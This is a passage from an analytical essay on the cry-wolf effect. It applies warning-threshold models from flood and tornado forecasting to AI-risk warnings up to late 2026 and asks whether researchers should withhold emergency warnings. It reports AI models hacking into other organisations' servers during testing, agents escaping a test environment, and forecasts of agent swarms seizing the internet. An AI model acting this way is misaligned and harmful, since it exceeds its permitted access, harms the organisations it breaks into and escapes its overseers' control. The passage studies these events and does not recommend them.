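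Milder intolerance of false alarms also has a large effect. When C/L is 1% and λ is about 0.2, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold is about 30%, and that using it instead of 1% reduces the average cost by more than half. By their formula, compliance rises from 40% to 79%, and the average cost falls from 0.305 to 0.148. If everyone complied with warnings at a 1% threshold, the average cost would be only 0.01. Raising the threshold removes about half of the cost added by intolerance, so persuading people to tolerate false alarms would reduce the average cost much more.

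The benefit is much smaller when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They respond only to forecasts that are almost certain, which are very rare, and the best threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%. The benefit is also small when acting costs half as much as the loss it prevents.

Roulston and Smith assumed the compliance curve behind these figures, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. Their model also leaves out any trust people lose because of misses. In the road-salting experiment, raising the threshold caused more misses and did not significantly increase compliance.

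In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose preparedness depended equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose by 0.1 after each correct warning and fell by 0.1 after each false alarm or miss. Very low thresholds for issuing warnings increased the total damage even when acting on a warning cost nothing, because frequent false alarms left people unprepared for real floods. In one run, a series of false alarms over ten years led to greater damage from a severe flood 12 years later, although the forecasters had correctly warned of it.

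In Sawada and colleagues' simulation, trust mattered more in communities with high levees, where floods were rare, because residents had few floods to remember and forecasters had few chances to win back trust with a correct warning. The best threshold for issuing a warning was higher when false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. The simulation assumed the cry-wolf effect, so the results show what would follow from the effect but are not evidence that it occurs.

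### When the warner and the listener have different costs

A warning can be worth giving even if some of the people who hear it should not act on it. Suppose a valley has a 3% chance of a flood that would cost each household 100. A family that can leave at a cost of 1 should go, but a farmer who would have to move a herd at a cost of 10 should stay unless the probability reaches 10%. If most households are like the family, the forecaster should warn the valley. A farmer who stays may still believe the forecast completely.

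The decision to warn also has consequences for the official who makes it. An official has reason to warn too often if the public would blame them for an unannounced flood but not for a needless evacuation, and too rarely if they expect ridicule for a false alarm.

*Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of the second problem in ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame if they were wrong. They expected others to see them as alarmist and hold them responsible for wasting society's resources. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning, or when there was no objective evidence of the risk. Participants who could warn anonymously rated their willingness at 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.56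 for those who would be named.

This reason for silence differs from the one in the repeated-warning rule. V measures how much later warnings would help the public, not how much a false alarm would hurt the forecaster's career. A forecaster who includes her own embarrassment in V will set her threshold for warning too high.

A warner's current reputation may matter too. Under the simple rule, it doesn't change the threshold for warning. If half the audience has stopped responding, a warning today does half as much good, but a false alarm also destroys half as much future response. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* reaches a different conclusion using a game in which a public agency receives private information about repeated threats and the listener judges how accurate that information is. An agency with a low reputation downplays threats to protect its future influence, and one with a high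 reputation sometimes exaggerates them. Only an agency with a moderate reputation discloses everything it knows. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason for some real false alarms and omissions.

When a risk is shared, as with climate change, each person who heeds a warning bears the full burden of acting but receives only a small part of the benefit. Acting may therefore not be worthwhile for any individual, even if everyone would be better off if all of them acted. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, argue that strategic problems might explain why years of scientific reports have not made people sufficiently aware of climate risks. If so, making scientists more credible would solve only part of the problem.

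### Options between a full warning and silence

A forecaster can issue different levels of warning. Suppose that over many years she receives 1,000 weak signals, each with a 3% chance of a flood, and 100 strong ones, each with a 30% chance. If she sounds the same alarm for all of them, 60 of 1,100 alarms will be true, or 5.5%. If she uses two levels, 30% of the higher-level alarms will be true, and the lower level will still cover the 30 floods that follow weak signals. People can respond to the lower level with a small precaution, such as moving the car uphill. A false alarm at that level should also reduce trust less, because the forecaster said only that a flood was possible.

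Warning levels work only if people understand them. Paté-Cornell notes that the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts did not make clear what an alert meant or what people should do. A lower level can also be falsely reassuring. During the Japanese tsunami warning of April 2026, some residents stayed where they were because it was not a major warning.

Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters who state the probability don't have to guess other people's costs or their tolerance of false alarms. In the laboratory experiments, probabilities weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. People may still treat a 5% chance as a failed prediction, as the villagers did in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. A probability is also little use to someone who has only seconds to act.

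If there is time, the forecaster can first tell a few people who are able to check. Suppose a sensor indicates a 3% chance that a dam is failing, and engineers can rule out nine in ten false signals without ever dismissing a real one. If they can't rule this one out, the probability that the dam is failing rises to

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 24%.

A signal that was too weak for a public warning at a threshold of 8.3% is now strong enough for one. Only about 13% of such signals would reach the public. But the inspection uses time that residents could have spent getting to high ground. If the dam failed during the inspection and residents learned that officials had known of the danger, they would probably lose more trust than after an ordinary miss.

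Forecasters can also reduce the damage each false alarm does instead of issuing fewer warnings. Mackie advises that a false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why it was false, though she distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. If an explanation reduced d from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold in the main example would fall from 8.3% to 2.9%, and the forecaster could warn of many more real floods.

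### Whether forecasters have held back

Some forecasters have used thresholds that look too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule. Roulston and Smith report that the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reached 60%. They suggest that imperfect compliance could justify this threshold, and Sawada and colleagues infer that many forecasters believe in the cry-wolf effect. Neither paper gives evidence that the Met Office chose 60% for that reason. The benefit would have been small, because Roulston and Smith's model justifies 60% only if people are so intolerant of false alarms that the higher threshold saves less than 5%.

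American tornado warnings are closer to a deliberate case of withholding warnings to preserve credibility. The National Weather Service wanted fewer false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent, and in 2012 its forecasters seem to have started requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. After that, they warned of a smaller share of tornadoes before touchdown. It is much harder to tell whether people responded better to the remaining warnings, because the main surveys compared counties with different false-alarm records, not the same counties before and after the change.

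For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the same agency responded to public scepticism by strengthening its warning. Mackie recounts that it asked people in the storm's direct path to err on the side of caution if they thought the danger was exaggerated. The repeated-warning rule supports this choice, since their chance of serious harm was probably well above any threshold in the table.

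## Whether past AI warnings were false alarms

Companies that build AI and researchers who study it have repeatedly warned that it could do serious harm or even kill everyone. Critics accuse them of crying wolf, and people who warn about AI may already have lost some of the credibility that forecasters hope to protect when they hold back weak warnings.

### The accusation

Developers have repeatedly described an AI system as dangerous and then released it, or a more powerful one, and no catastrophe has followed. Many of the people giving these warnings work for companies that benefit from seeming to have powerful technology. Critics argue that anyone who has heard several such warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be false. In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were already starting to discount the predictions, because systems "keep being released and keep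 not ending the world".

More critics accused the AI industry of crying wolf after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. A month later, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, wrote that the industry had announced imminent dangers for years and that "none of that has come to pass". Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called such warnings a "human extinction humble brag" because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, had already compared an earlier warning to the fable, but said that the company, unlike the boy, was also trying to sell shares.

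Several critics accept that the warners are sincere. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour does not doubt Coxon's good faith. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon accurately reported what people at the companies believe, but argues that talk of extinction brings the companies more investment. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be alarm and advertising at once, and points out that both companies were then considering trillion-dollar stock market flotations.

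A warning from a company that stands to gain by giving it is weaker evidence of danger, but it can still be true. Suppose a company with nothing to gain would warn 80% of the time if its product were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. A listener who hears its warning should multiply the odds that the product is dangerous by four. If the hope of profit raised the 20% to 60%, the same warning would multiply those odds by only about 1.3.

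Listeners should give more weight to warnings from people with less to gain. Coxon left before his first shares in Anthropic vested, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The mathematician Alan Turing had no AI company to promote when he predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Both may have been wrong, but a wish to sell AI doesn't explain their warnings.

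### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but published only a much smaller version of it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It does not mention extinction or any other catastrophe, and it gives no probability or date. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it was not sure the decision was right.

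Within a day, critics accused OpenAI of hype. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that most academic language researchers reacted badly, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This is limited evidence against the warning, because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that some of the feared misuse was possible by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

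However, the tests gave little reason to fear the full model more than the next largest version, which OpenAI had released in August. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version's.

The warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm, though it concerned modest harms and the precaution was a nine-month delay in release. The broader fear that people would use AI to deceive others has partly come true with later systems. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents the use of AI for fraud and for sexual images of people who had not consented.

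### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that the laboratories were racing to build digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

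Two months later, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which quotes the statement, says the risk comes from advanced, future systems.

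The laboratories did not pause, and more than three years later no catastrophe has followed. This is evidence against the prediction that the next few models would cause one, but neither text contains that prediction. Jones cites the extinction statement as an example of risks that the industry called imminent, but the statement gives no date for the risk. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledged, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

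People could sign the letter without believing that AI would cause human extinction. Gary Marcus signed it, and in September 2026 he told his readers not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030.

Texts this broad are almost impossible to refute, so their signatories can claim little credit if something goes wrong. If AI caused a disaster in 2040, nobody could fairly say that the extinction statement had predicted it.

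### A search for failed predictions

In early 2025 the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who is worried about AI, tried to find out which predictions the critics had in mind. She looked at several published accusations, from social media posts to an opinion article in Forbes, and none cited a specific failed prediction. She then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false.

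Nobody sent her one that met this standard. Some replies cited GPT-2, and others named the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could suddenly improve itself and overpower humanity but refuses to say when. She thought critics had every right to be suspicious of a disaster that can be postponed indefinitely. She also addressed accusations against the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast false until 2043.

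The most damaging replies were about proposals for regulation. Many of these proposals use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough measure of its power. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), by the policy organisation The Future Society, proposed tiers of rules for the European Union. The organisation thought models in one tier, from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations, could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers had not intended. Meta had already let the public download a model above the lower limit that summer. By early 2024, other AI-safety groups had also proposed rules that would have outlawed the open release of existing models.

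People may set a threshold for regulation low, as they would for a smoke alarm, because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Such a threshold isn't a prediction that every system above it will cause harm. But people were already using models trained with more than 10²³ operations without disaster, so a limit at that level would have flagged many harmless systems. Hastings-Woodhouse considered proposing it a mistake that made those warning about AI look alarmist.

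The closest thing to a clear false alarm came from StopAI, a protest group. According to one reply, StopAI had claimed that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked causing extinction and had demanded that developers delete all such models, then removed the claim from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse could not confirm this but found it plausible.

Her search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and most of her followers shared her views. She also asked only for specific predictions, which excluded vague ones. Those can hurt a warner's credibility too if listeners take them to mean that disaster is near. A better test would collect every public warning over a fixed period, including those from little-known people, and have judges who disagree about AI score them. She thinks it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity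 has appeared within ten years at most.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Most AI warnings are about the future, but in April 2026 Anthropic warned about a model it already had. It said Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than earlier models that it would let only selected organisations use it, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Reactions to Claude Mythos were divided. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that its ability to find and exploit software flaws was not new. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the flaws they gave it, while GPT-3.5 could exploit none. Those flaws were already known, but Newport added that finding unknown ones was not new either. Marcus was more favourable than he would be in September, and in *What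 should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* treats the model as a case of long-predicted risks becoming real.

The warning was partly right. It was about an existing ability, so outsiders could check it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding them.

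It is harder to say whether the restriction prevented any harm. If criminals did not use Mythos for a wave of attacks, that may be because they could not get it or because the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. The year-2000 computer bug left the same uncertainty. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A critic could count this as another supposedly dangerous system released without a catastrophe, although the public did not get the unrestricted system that Anthropic had warned about.

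### Incidents in the summer of 2026

Some events support the warnings. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and called this a "significant security incident". Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

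These are the companies' own accounts, so they too could be self-promotion. But a company that admits breaking into someone else's computers risks lawsuits and regulation, and the victims can contradict its account. That makes the disclosures better evidence than a general statement that AI is dangerous.

It is unclear how much the OpenAI and Anthropic cases show about everyday use. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes the systems involved as unusual, with hacking tools, few restrictions and long periods without supervision. He contrasts them with ordinary coding assistants. OpenAI scanned records of tens of millions of interactions with such assistants and found no severe incident.

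The incidents support the 2023 letter's claim that developers cannot reliably control their systems. They provide much less evidence about extinction, which would require AI to escape control permanently and then kill people who were trying to stop it. Newport doubts that systems of this kind can become superintelligent but expects them to cause serious harm anyway.

### The warnings of September 2026

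Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both and calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger also said the risk from existing models was low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). The safe release of today's models therefore can't refute his estimate.

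Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a warning with a much closer date. According to ABC News, he said that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months.

Hamiel complains that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen, and Marcus says that Coxon didn't. The complaint is fair to make about Coxon's posts. A warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen is hard to check and deserves less confidence, but the missing explanation doesn't make it a false alarm.

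Sorted by what their authors claimed, the main warnings look like this:

| Warning | What might happen | Stated probability | By when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None | No date | Nearly false for GPT-2, partly borne out by later systems |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Serious risks, including loss of control | None | No date | Partly borne out on control, otherwise untestable |
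| Extinction statement, 2023 | Extinction | None | No date | Untestable |
| The Future Society's lower limit, 2023 | Existential risk from a misaligned model | None | No date | Not a prediction, but set too low |
| Anthropic on Mythos, April 2026 | Much more capable hacking | Stated as fact | Already true | Partly borne out |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | "Could" | End of the decade | Unexpired |
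| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | More than 10% | September 2036 | Unexpired, and possibly low-probability |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet | "Might", without more safeguards | March to September 2027 | Unexpired |

No AI catastrophe has happened, as the critics say, but none of these warnings predicted one by a date that has passed. The record contains one near-false alarm about a modest harm, a badly placed limit, and several claims that cannot yet be judged and may never be. The warners can claim little credit either, because their successes concern hacking and control, not extinction.

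Even when Hubinger's ten years are over, survival will be only weak evidence about whether he was right. If a listener starts out thinking that his figure, taken as 10%, and a sceptic's figure of practically zero are equally likely to be correct, then by Bayes' theorem ten safe years should lower the listener's confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 47% (0.9/1.9). Had the forecast been 90%, confidence in it would fall from 50% to 9% (0.1/1.1).

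No one would be left to see a warning of extinction come true, so people who give such warnings can gain trust only from smaller events along the way, such as the hacking incidents. Tornado forecasters, by contrast, can regain trust lost to a false alarm when a later warning proves correct.

The public may also judge an AI warning by something the speaker did not say. Davila Montenegro worries that people will repeat Coxon's "could" as a deadline. If millions remember in 2031 that an insider said AI would kill everyone by 2030, they will count his warning as a false alarm, however carefully he phrased it. The residents who heard tornado warnings also judged them by what they had understood.

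### Whether the public has stopped listening

Roose and Jones both describe a cry-wolf effect among the public. Jones writes that citizens "no longer know what to believe". Neither gives data for this, and Jones himself says that 89% of the public support regulating AI. No study seems to have measured a cry-wolf effect for AI warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the closest experiments, but they tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. The participants had not first seen other warnings fail, so the result shows only that a warning can still raise concern.

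Polls show no collapse in concern about AI. The Center for AI Safety cited one in May 2023 in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The Pew Research Center, which repeats its questions, found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose around the time of the 2023 warnings and stayed high for two years, although no AI catastrophe occurred. But people can fear for their jobs or dislike chatbots without believing that AI could cause extinction, and neither poll measured trust in the people who issued the warnings.

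Attention has not steadily declined either. Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers had already left AI companies with public warnings before Coxon did. paddo compares how often people viewed their posts on X, formerly Twitter:

| Resignation | Views |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million |

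Coxon's warning drew 28 times as many views as Leike's, whereas it should have drawn fewer if repeated warnings had exhausted the public's attention. paddo thinks it drew more because senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon, which is a kind of corroboration. The summer's hacking incidents may also have made people more willing to listen. Views measure only attention, though, and many readers may have thought the post absurd.

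Researchers could use Amodei's warning to measure the effect directly, because its date will soon pass. They could ask a large group of people now how much they trust warnings from AI companies, then ask them again after September 2027 if no swarm has shown that it could take over the internet. Comparing people who had heard of the prediction with those who had not would help separate the effect of its failure from the effects of other changes during that time. They would also need to ask people why they thought nothing had happened, since Amodei said that better safeguards could prevent it.

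## Whether fear of crying wolf should hold back AI emergency warnings

Some AI researchers worry that repeated warnings about AI will make people less willing to listen, but nobody has measured whether earlier warnings have had this effect. An emergency warning requires more of its audience than the broad statements of 2023 did because someone must act at once, for example by shutting down a system that seems to be escaping its developer's control. A researcher with worrying but incomplete evidence may be tempted to save her credibility for a clearer case.

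### The argument for waiting

The case for holding back has four premises:

1. An emergency warning given now will probably be followed by no visible disaster.
2. That will weaken the response to later warnings.
3. Later warnings will be better founded and will matter more.
4. Staying silent costs no credibility.

If all four are true, researchers should wait.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies existential risk, raised this worry in 2023, when leading scientists and company heads had just begun to speak publicly about extinction. He feared that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. He imagined that by 2028 people would have seen many benefits of AI and some of the harms that critics of existing systems had predicted, but nothing close to a catastrophe. Politicians who had staked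 their reputations on the danger would look foolish, and they would be harder to persuade again just as the danger was becoming acute.

Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought the campaign might prove necessary. He advised warners to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, to cooperate with people who work on AI's present harms, and to prepare for a backlash. One person replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that the warnings would not look silly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed this was plausible. Another thought people would take years of useful and apparently harmless AI as proof that the warners had been wrong. Polls so far show that public concern has not collapsed, which fits the first view better.

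His caution was about a broad campaign over a danger that might be decades away. Withholding an emergency warning is harder to justify, because it requires showing that the credibility a researcher saves matters more than whatever her warning might prevent today.

### Why most sound warnings come to nothing

The first premise is true, but it would be true even of a perfect warner. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, points out that people should warn of terrible events while they are still unlikely, which means most of those events won't happen. When people act on a warning, as they did with the year-2000 computer bug, there may also be no disaster.

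When others asked whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over some earlier model, Grace hurried to say that she couldn't recall any such warning. She now thinks this was a mistake, because her reply implied that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. But she also recognizes that someone who only ever claims a small chance of disaster could raise any number of alarms and never be wrong. She proposes collecting detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

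One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the results, so lower scores are better. Suppose five of 100 possible disasters occur. Someone who said 5% every time scores 0.0475, and someone who said 50% every time scores 0.25, so an alarmist is soon easy to identify. But someone who said 0% every time scores 0.05, almost as good as the careful forecaster. A logarithmic score corrects this by giving an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so people who warn about AI would need to build their records on smaller predictions, such as when AI agents will first carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided.

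A commenter on Grace's argument replied that a warning can be worthwhile for the shepherd even when responding isn't worthwhile for his neighbours. A wolf might be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as giving a warning, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as responding. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, he should call and they should stay at home. After enough such calls they will stop listening, even when he has much better evidence. A good scoring system wouldn't solve this, because the neighbours may already believe him. He would have to make responding easier for them, or keep his loudest call for when a wolf is likely enough to justify their response too.

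### How far safe models should lower belief

The second premise is uncertain as a prediction about behaviour. False alarms had small effects in the seasonal-forecast experiment and mixed effects in surveys after tornadoes and hurricanes. Coxon's warning also spread much further than similar earlier ones, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

How much people *should* lower their belief is a separate question. The blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Alexander, 2024) describes a hypothetical patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 mg might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

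The doctor's warnings did not fail, because he never said that any particular dose would kill. In fact, the risk grew with each dose. If the fatal dose was equally likely to lie anywhere up to 2,000 mg, the risks would be:

| Next dose | Highest dose already survived | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | None | 5% |
| 250 mg | 100 mg | 8% |
| 500 mg | 250 mg | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 500 mg | 33% |

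Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. Critics of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of the largest models, said that people had worried about smaller models that turned out to be harmless. He replied that AI will surely be able to do something dangerous at some level of capability, and since nobody knows which level, it makes sense to check each time.

Even a listener who doubts that any dangerous level exists should not relax much. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous and a 50% chance that it does so at one of the next ten steps in capability, split evenly among them. The first step carries a 5% risk. After three safe steps, she should be 59% confident that AI never becomes dangerous, but the risk of the fourth step is 5.9%, slightly higher than that of the first. The risk rises because, if AI does become dangerous, it must now do so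 at one of the seven remaining steps.

Alexander accepts that this reasoning has limits. His example is a woman who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The risk does not have to rise from one election to the next, so her repeated failures should lower her credibility, quickly if she claimed to be 98% sure and slowly if she said 2%.

Whether AI resembles the drug or the elections depends on which danger people mean. The hacking incidents of 2026 support Alexander's view that capable systems will eventually be able to do serious damage. It is less clear that the chance of extinction must keep rising, because developers may improve their safeguards as fast as their models. His argument is also a better reason to keep worrying about AI than to keep trusting the people who issue warnings. A doctor who gives the same warning about every dose is right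 to be cautious, but his warning does not help anyone distinguish the risk of 500 mg from that of 1,000 mg. An emergency warning claims that a particular system is dangerous now. If such claims keep proving false, listeners should trust the next one less, even if they remain as worried about AI as before.

### Whether a clearer sign will come

The third premise holds only if better evidence will arrive before it is too late. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no unmistakable sign will come. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that can think as flexibly as a person.

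In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student seems to have seen the others looking calm and stayed calm too.

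According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks AI will produce many warning signs but no such alarm, because experts will always be able to dispute what each advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could reasonably conclude that chess had been easier than they thought.

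The people closest to a breakthrough have sometimes failed to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they fit his point, so they don't show how often experts make this mistake, but they do show that an expert's confidence that a breakthrough is far off can be very weak evidence.

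Events since then partly support him. In 2017, many people might have thought that AI agents escaping from a test environment would be a clear sign of danger. OpenAI's agents did so before the break-in at Hugging Face, yet observers still disagree about how much that incident shows. However, the third premise requires only better evidence than researchers have now, not an unmistakable sign. Someone who warned about GPT-2 in 2019 had to imagine how people might misuse it, whereas investigators of the break-in could study an actual incident.

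How long a researcher should wait depends on how likely a later warning is to work. Suppose the danger is real. Let *s* be the chance that a first warning given later would come in time and lead people to act, *a* the chance that they would act on a warning now, and *d* the fraction of the later chance that an ignored early warning would destroy. Waiting succeeds with probability *s*. Warning now, and again later if necessary, succeeds with probability

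a + (1 − a)(1 − d)s.

Warning now is therefore better when

a > ds / (1 − (1 − d)s).

Suppose *d* is 20%, a pessimistic figure for most public warnings. If a later warning would work 80% of the time, the researcher should speak now only if her present evidence has at least a 44% chance of persuading people. That threshold falls to 12% if the later warning would work 40% of the time, and to about 2% if it would work 10% of the time. So if Yudkowsky is even roughly right, the case for waiting is weak. The formula leaves out the losses from acting on a false alarm, which the rule for repeated warnings includes.

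The columnist Thomas Friedman argued for warning now in *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026), which opens with Donald Trump's prediction in early 2020 that Covid would "miraculously" go away by April. The column's Spanish version, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), summarizes his argument that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, should cooperate to contain AI before a crisis forces them to act too late. A week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026), Friedman wrote that Trump and his party had better pray that the surprise before the midterm elections would not be "a major, destructive A.I. event".

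The comparison with Covid shows that waiting can do serious harm when a danger grows quickly. But Covid had already killed about a thousand people in China when Trump made his remark, and doctors could measure how it spread. The hacking incidents of 2026 are much weaker evidence of how large the danger from AI might become. The comparison therefore supports preparing for an emergency more strongly than declaring one.

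### What silence costs

The fourth premise is the weakest, because failing to warn of a real danger can also reduce trust, especially if people learn that researchers suspected the danger and kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Silence also affects how people behave when nothing has gone wrong. If researchers warn only when they are nearly certain, the public will hear nothing both when a model is safe and when its developers think it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. People who rely on that silence will feel safer than they should.

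A researcher's silence can discourage her colleagues from speaking. In Latané and Darley's experiment, the presence of two people who stayed calm stopped most participants from reporting smoke. If everyone on a safety team privately finds the evidence worrying but waits for someone else to speak, each will take the others' calm as a reason for doubt.

Staying silent doesn't reliably protect a warner's credibility either, because warners share a reputation. Jones counts old predictions that AI would take people's jobs against the extinction warnings of September 2026, without asking whether the same people made both. If listeners judge "the AI industry" as a whole, a careful researcher who holds back gains little while less careful people keep warning. Her silence may make things worse, since the public will then hear mostly from them.

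Waiting is still justified in some cases. If a researcher has weak evidence, expects a decisive test result on Friday, and has good reason to think nothing serious can happen before then, she should wait until Friday to alert the public. But this justifies only a short delay. A general policy of saving credibility for the real emergency could delay warnings indefinitely, because there may always be a clearer case ahead.

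### The decision to shut a system down

An official or company manager who receives the warning and has to decide whether to shut down a system needs to know which system is dangerous, what the evidence is, what to do and how soon. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon did not answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do.

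Past false alarms matter to the decision whether to issue a warning if they came from the same source and concerned the same kind of problem. If a monitoring program has reported 50 escapes and only one was real, the next report has about a 2% chance of being true before anyone examines the evidence for it. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 don't change that figure, because they came from a different source and concerned a different kind of problem.

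Suppose a company receives such a report. A real incident would do $10 billion of damage. Pausing the system for a day costs $5 million in lost business, and closing it for six months costs $900 million. During the pause, an outside team can examine the evidence. It confirms 90% of real incidents but also wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If the team confirms the report, the chance that it is true rises from 2% to

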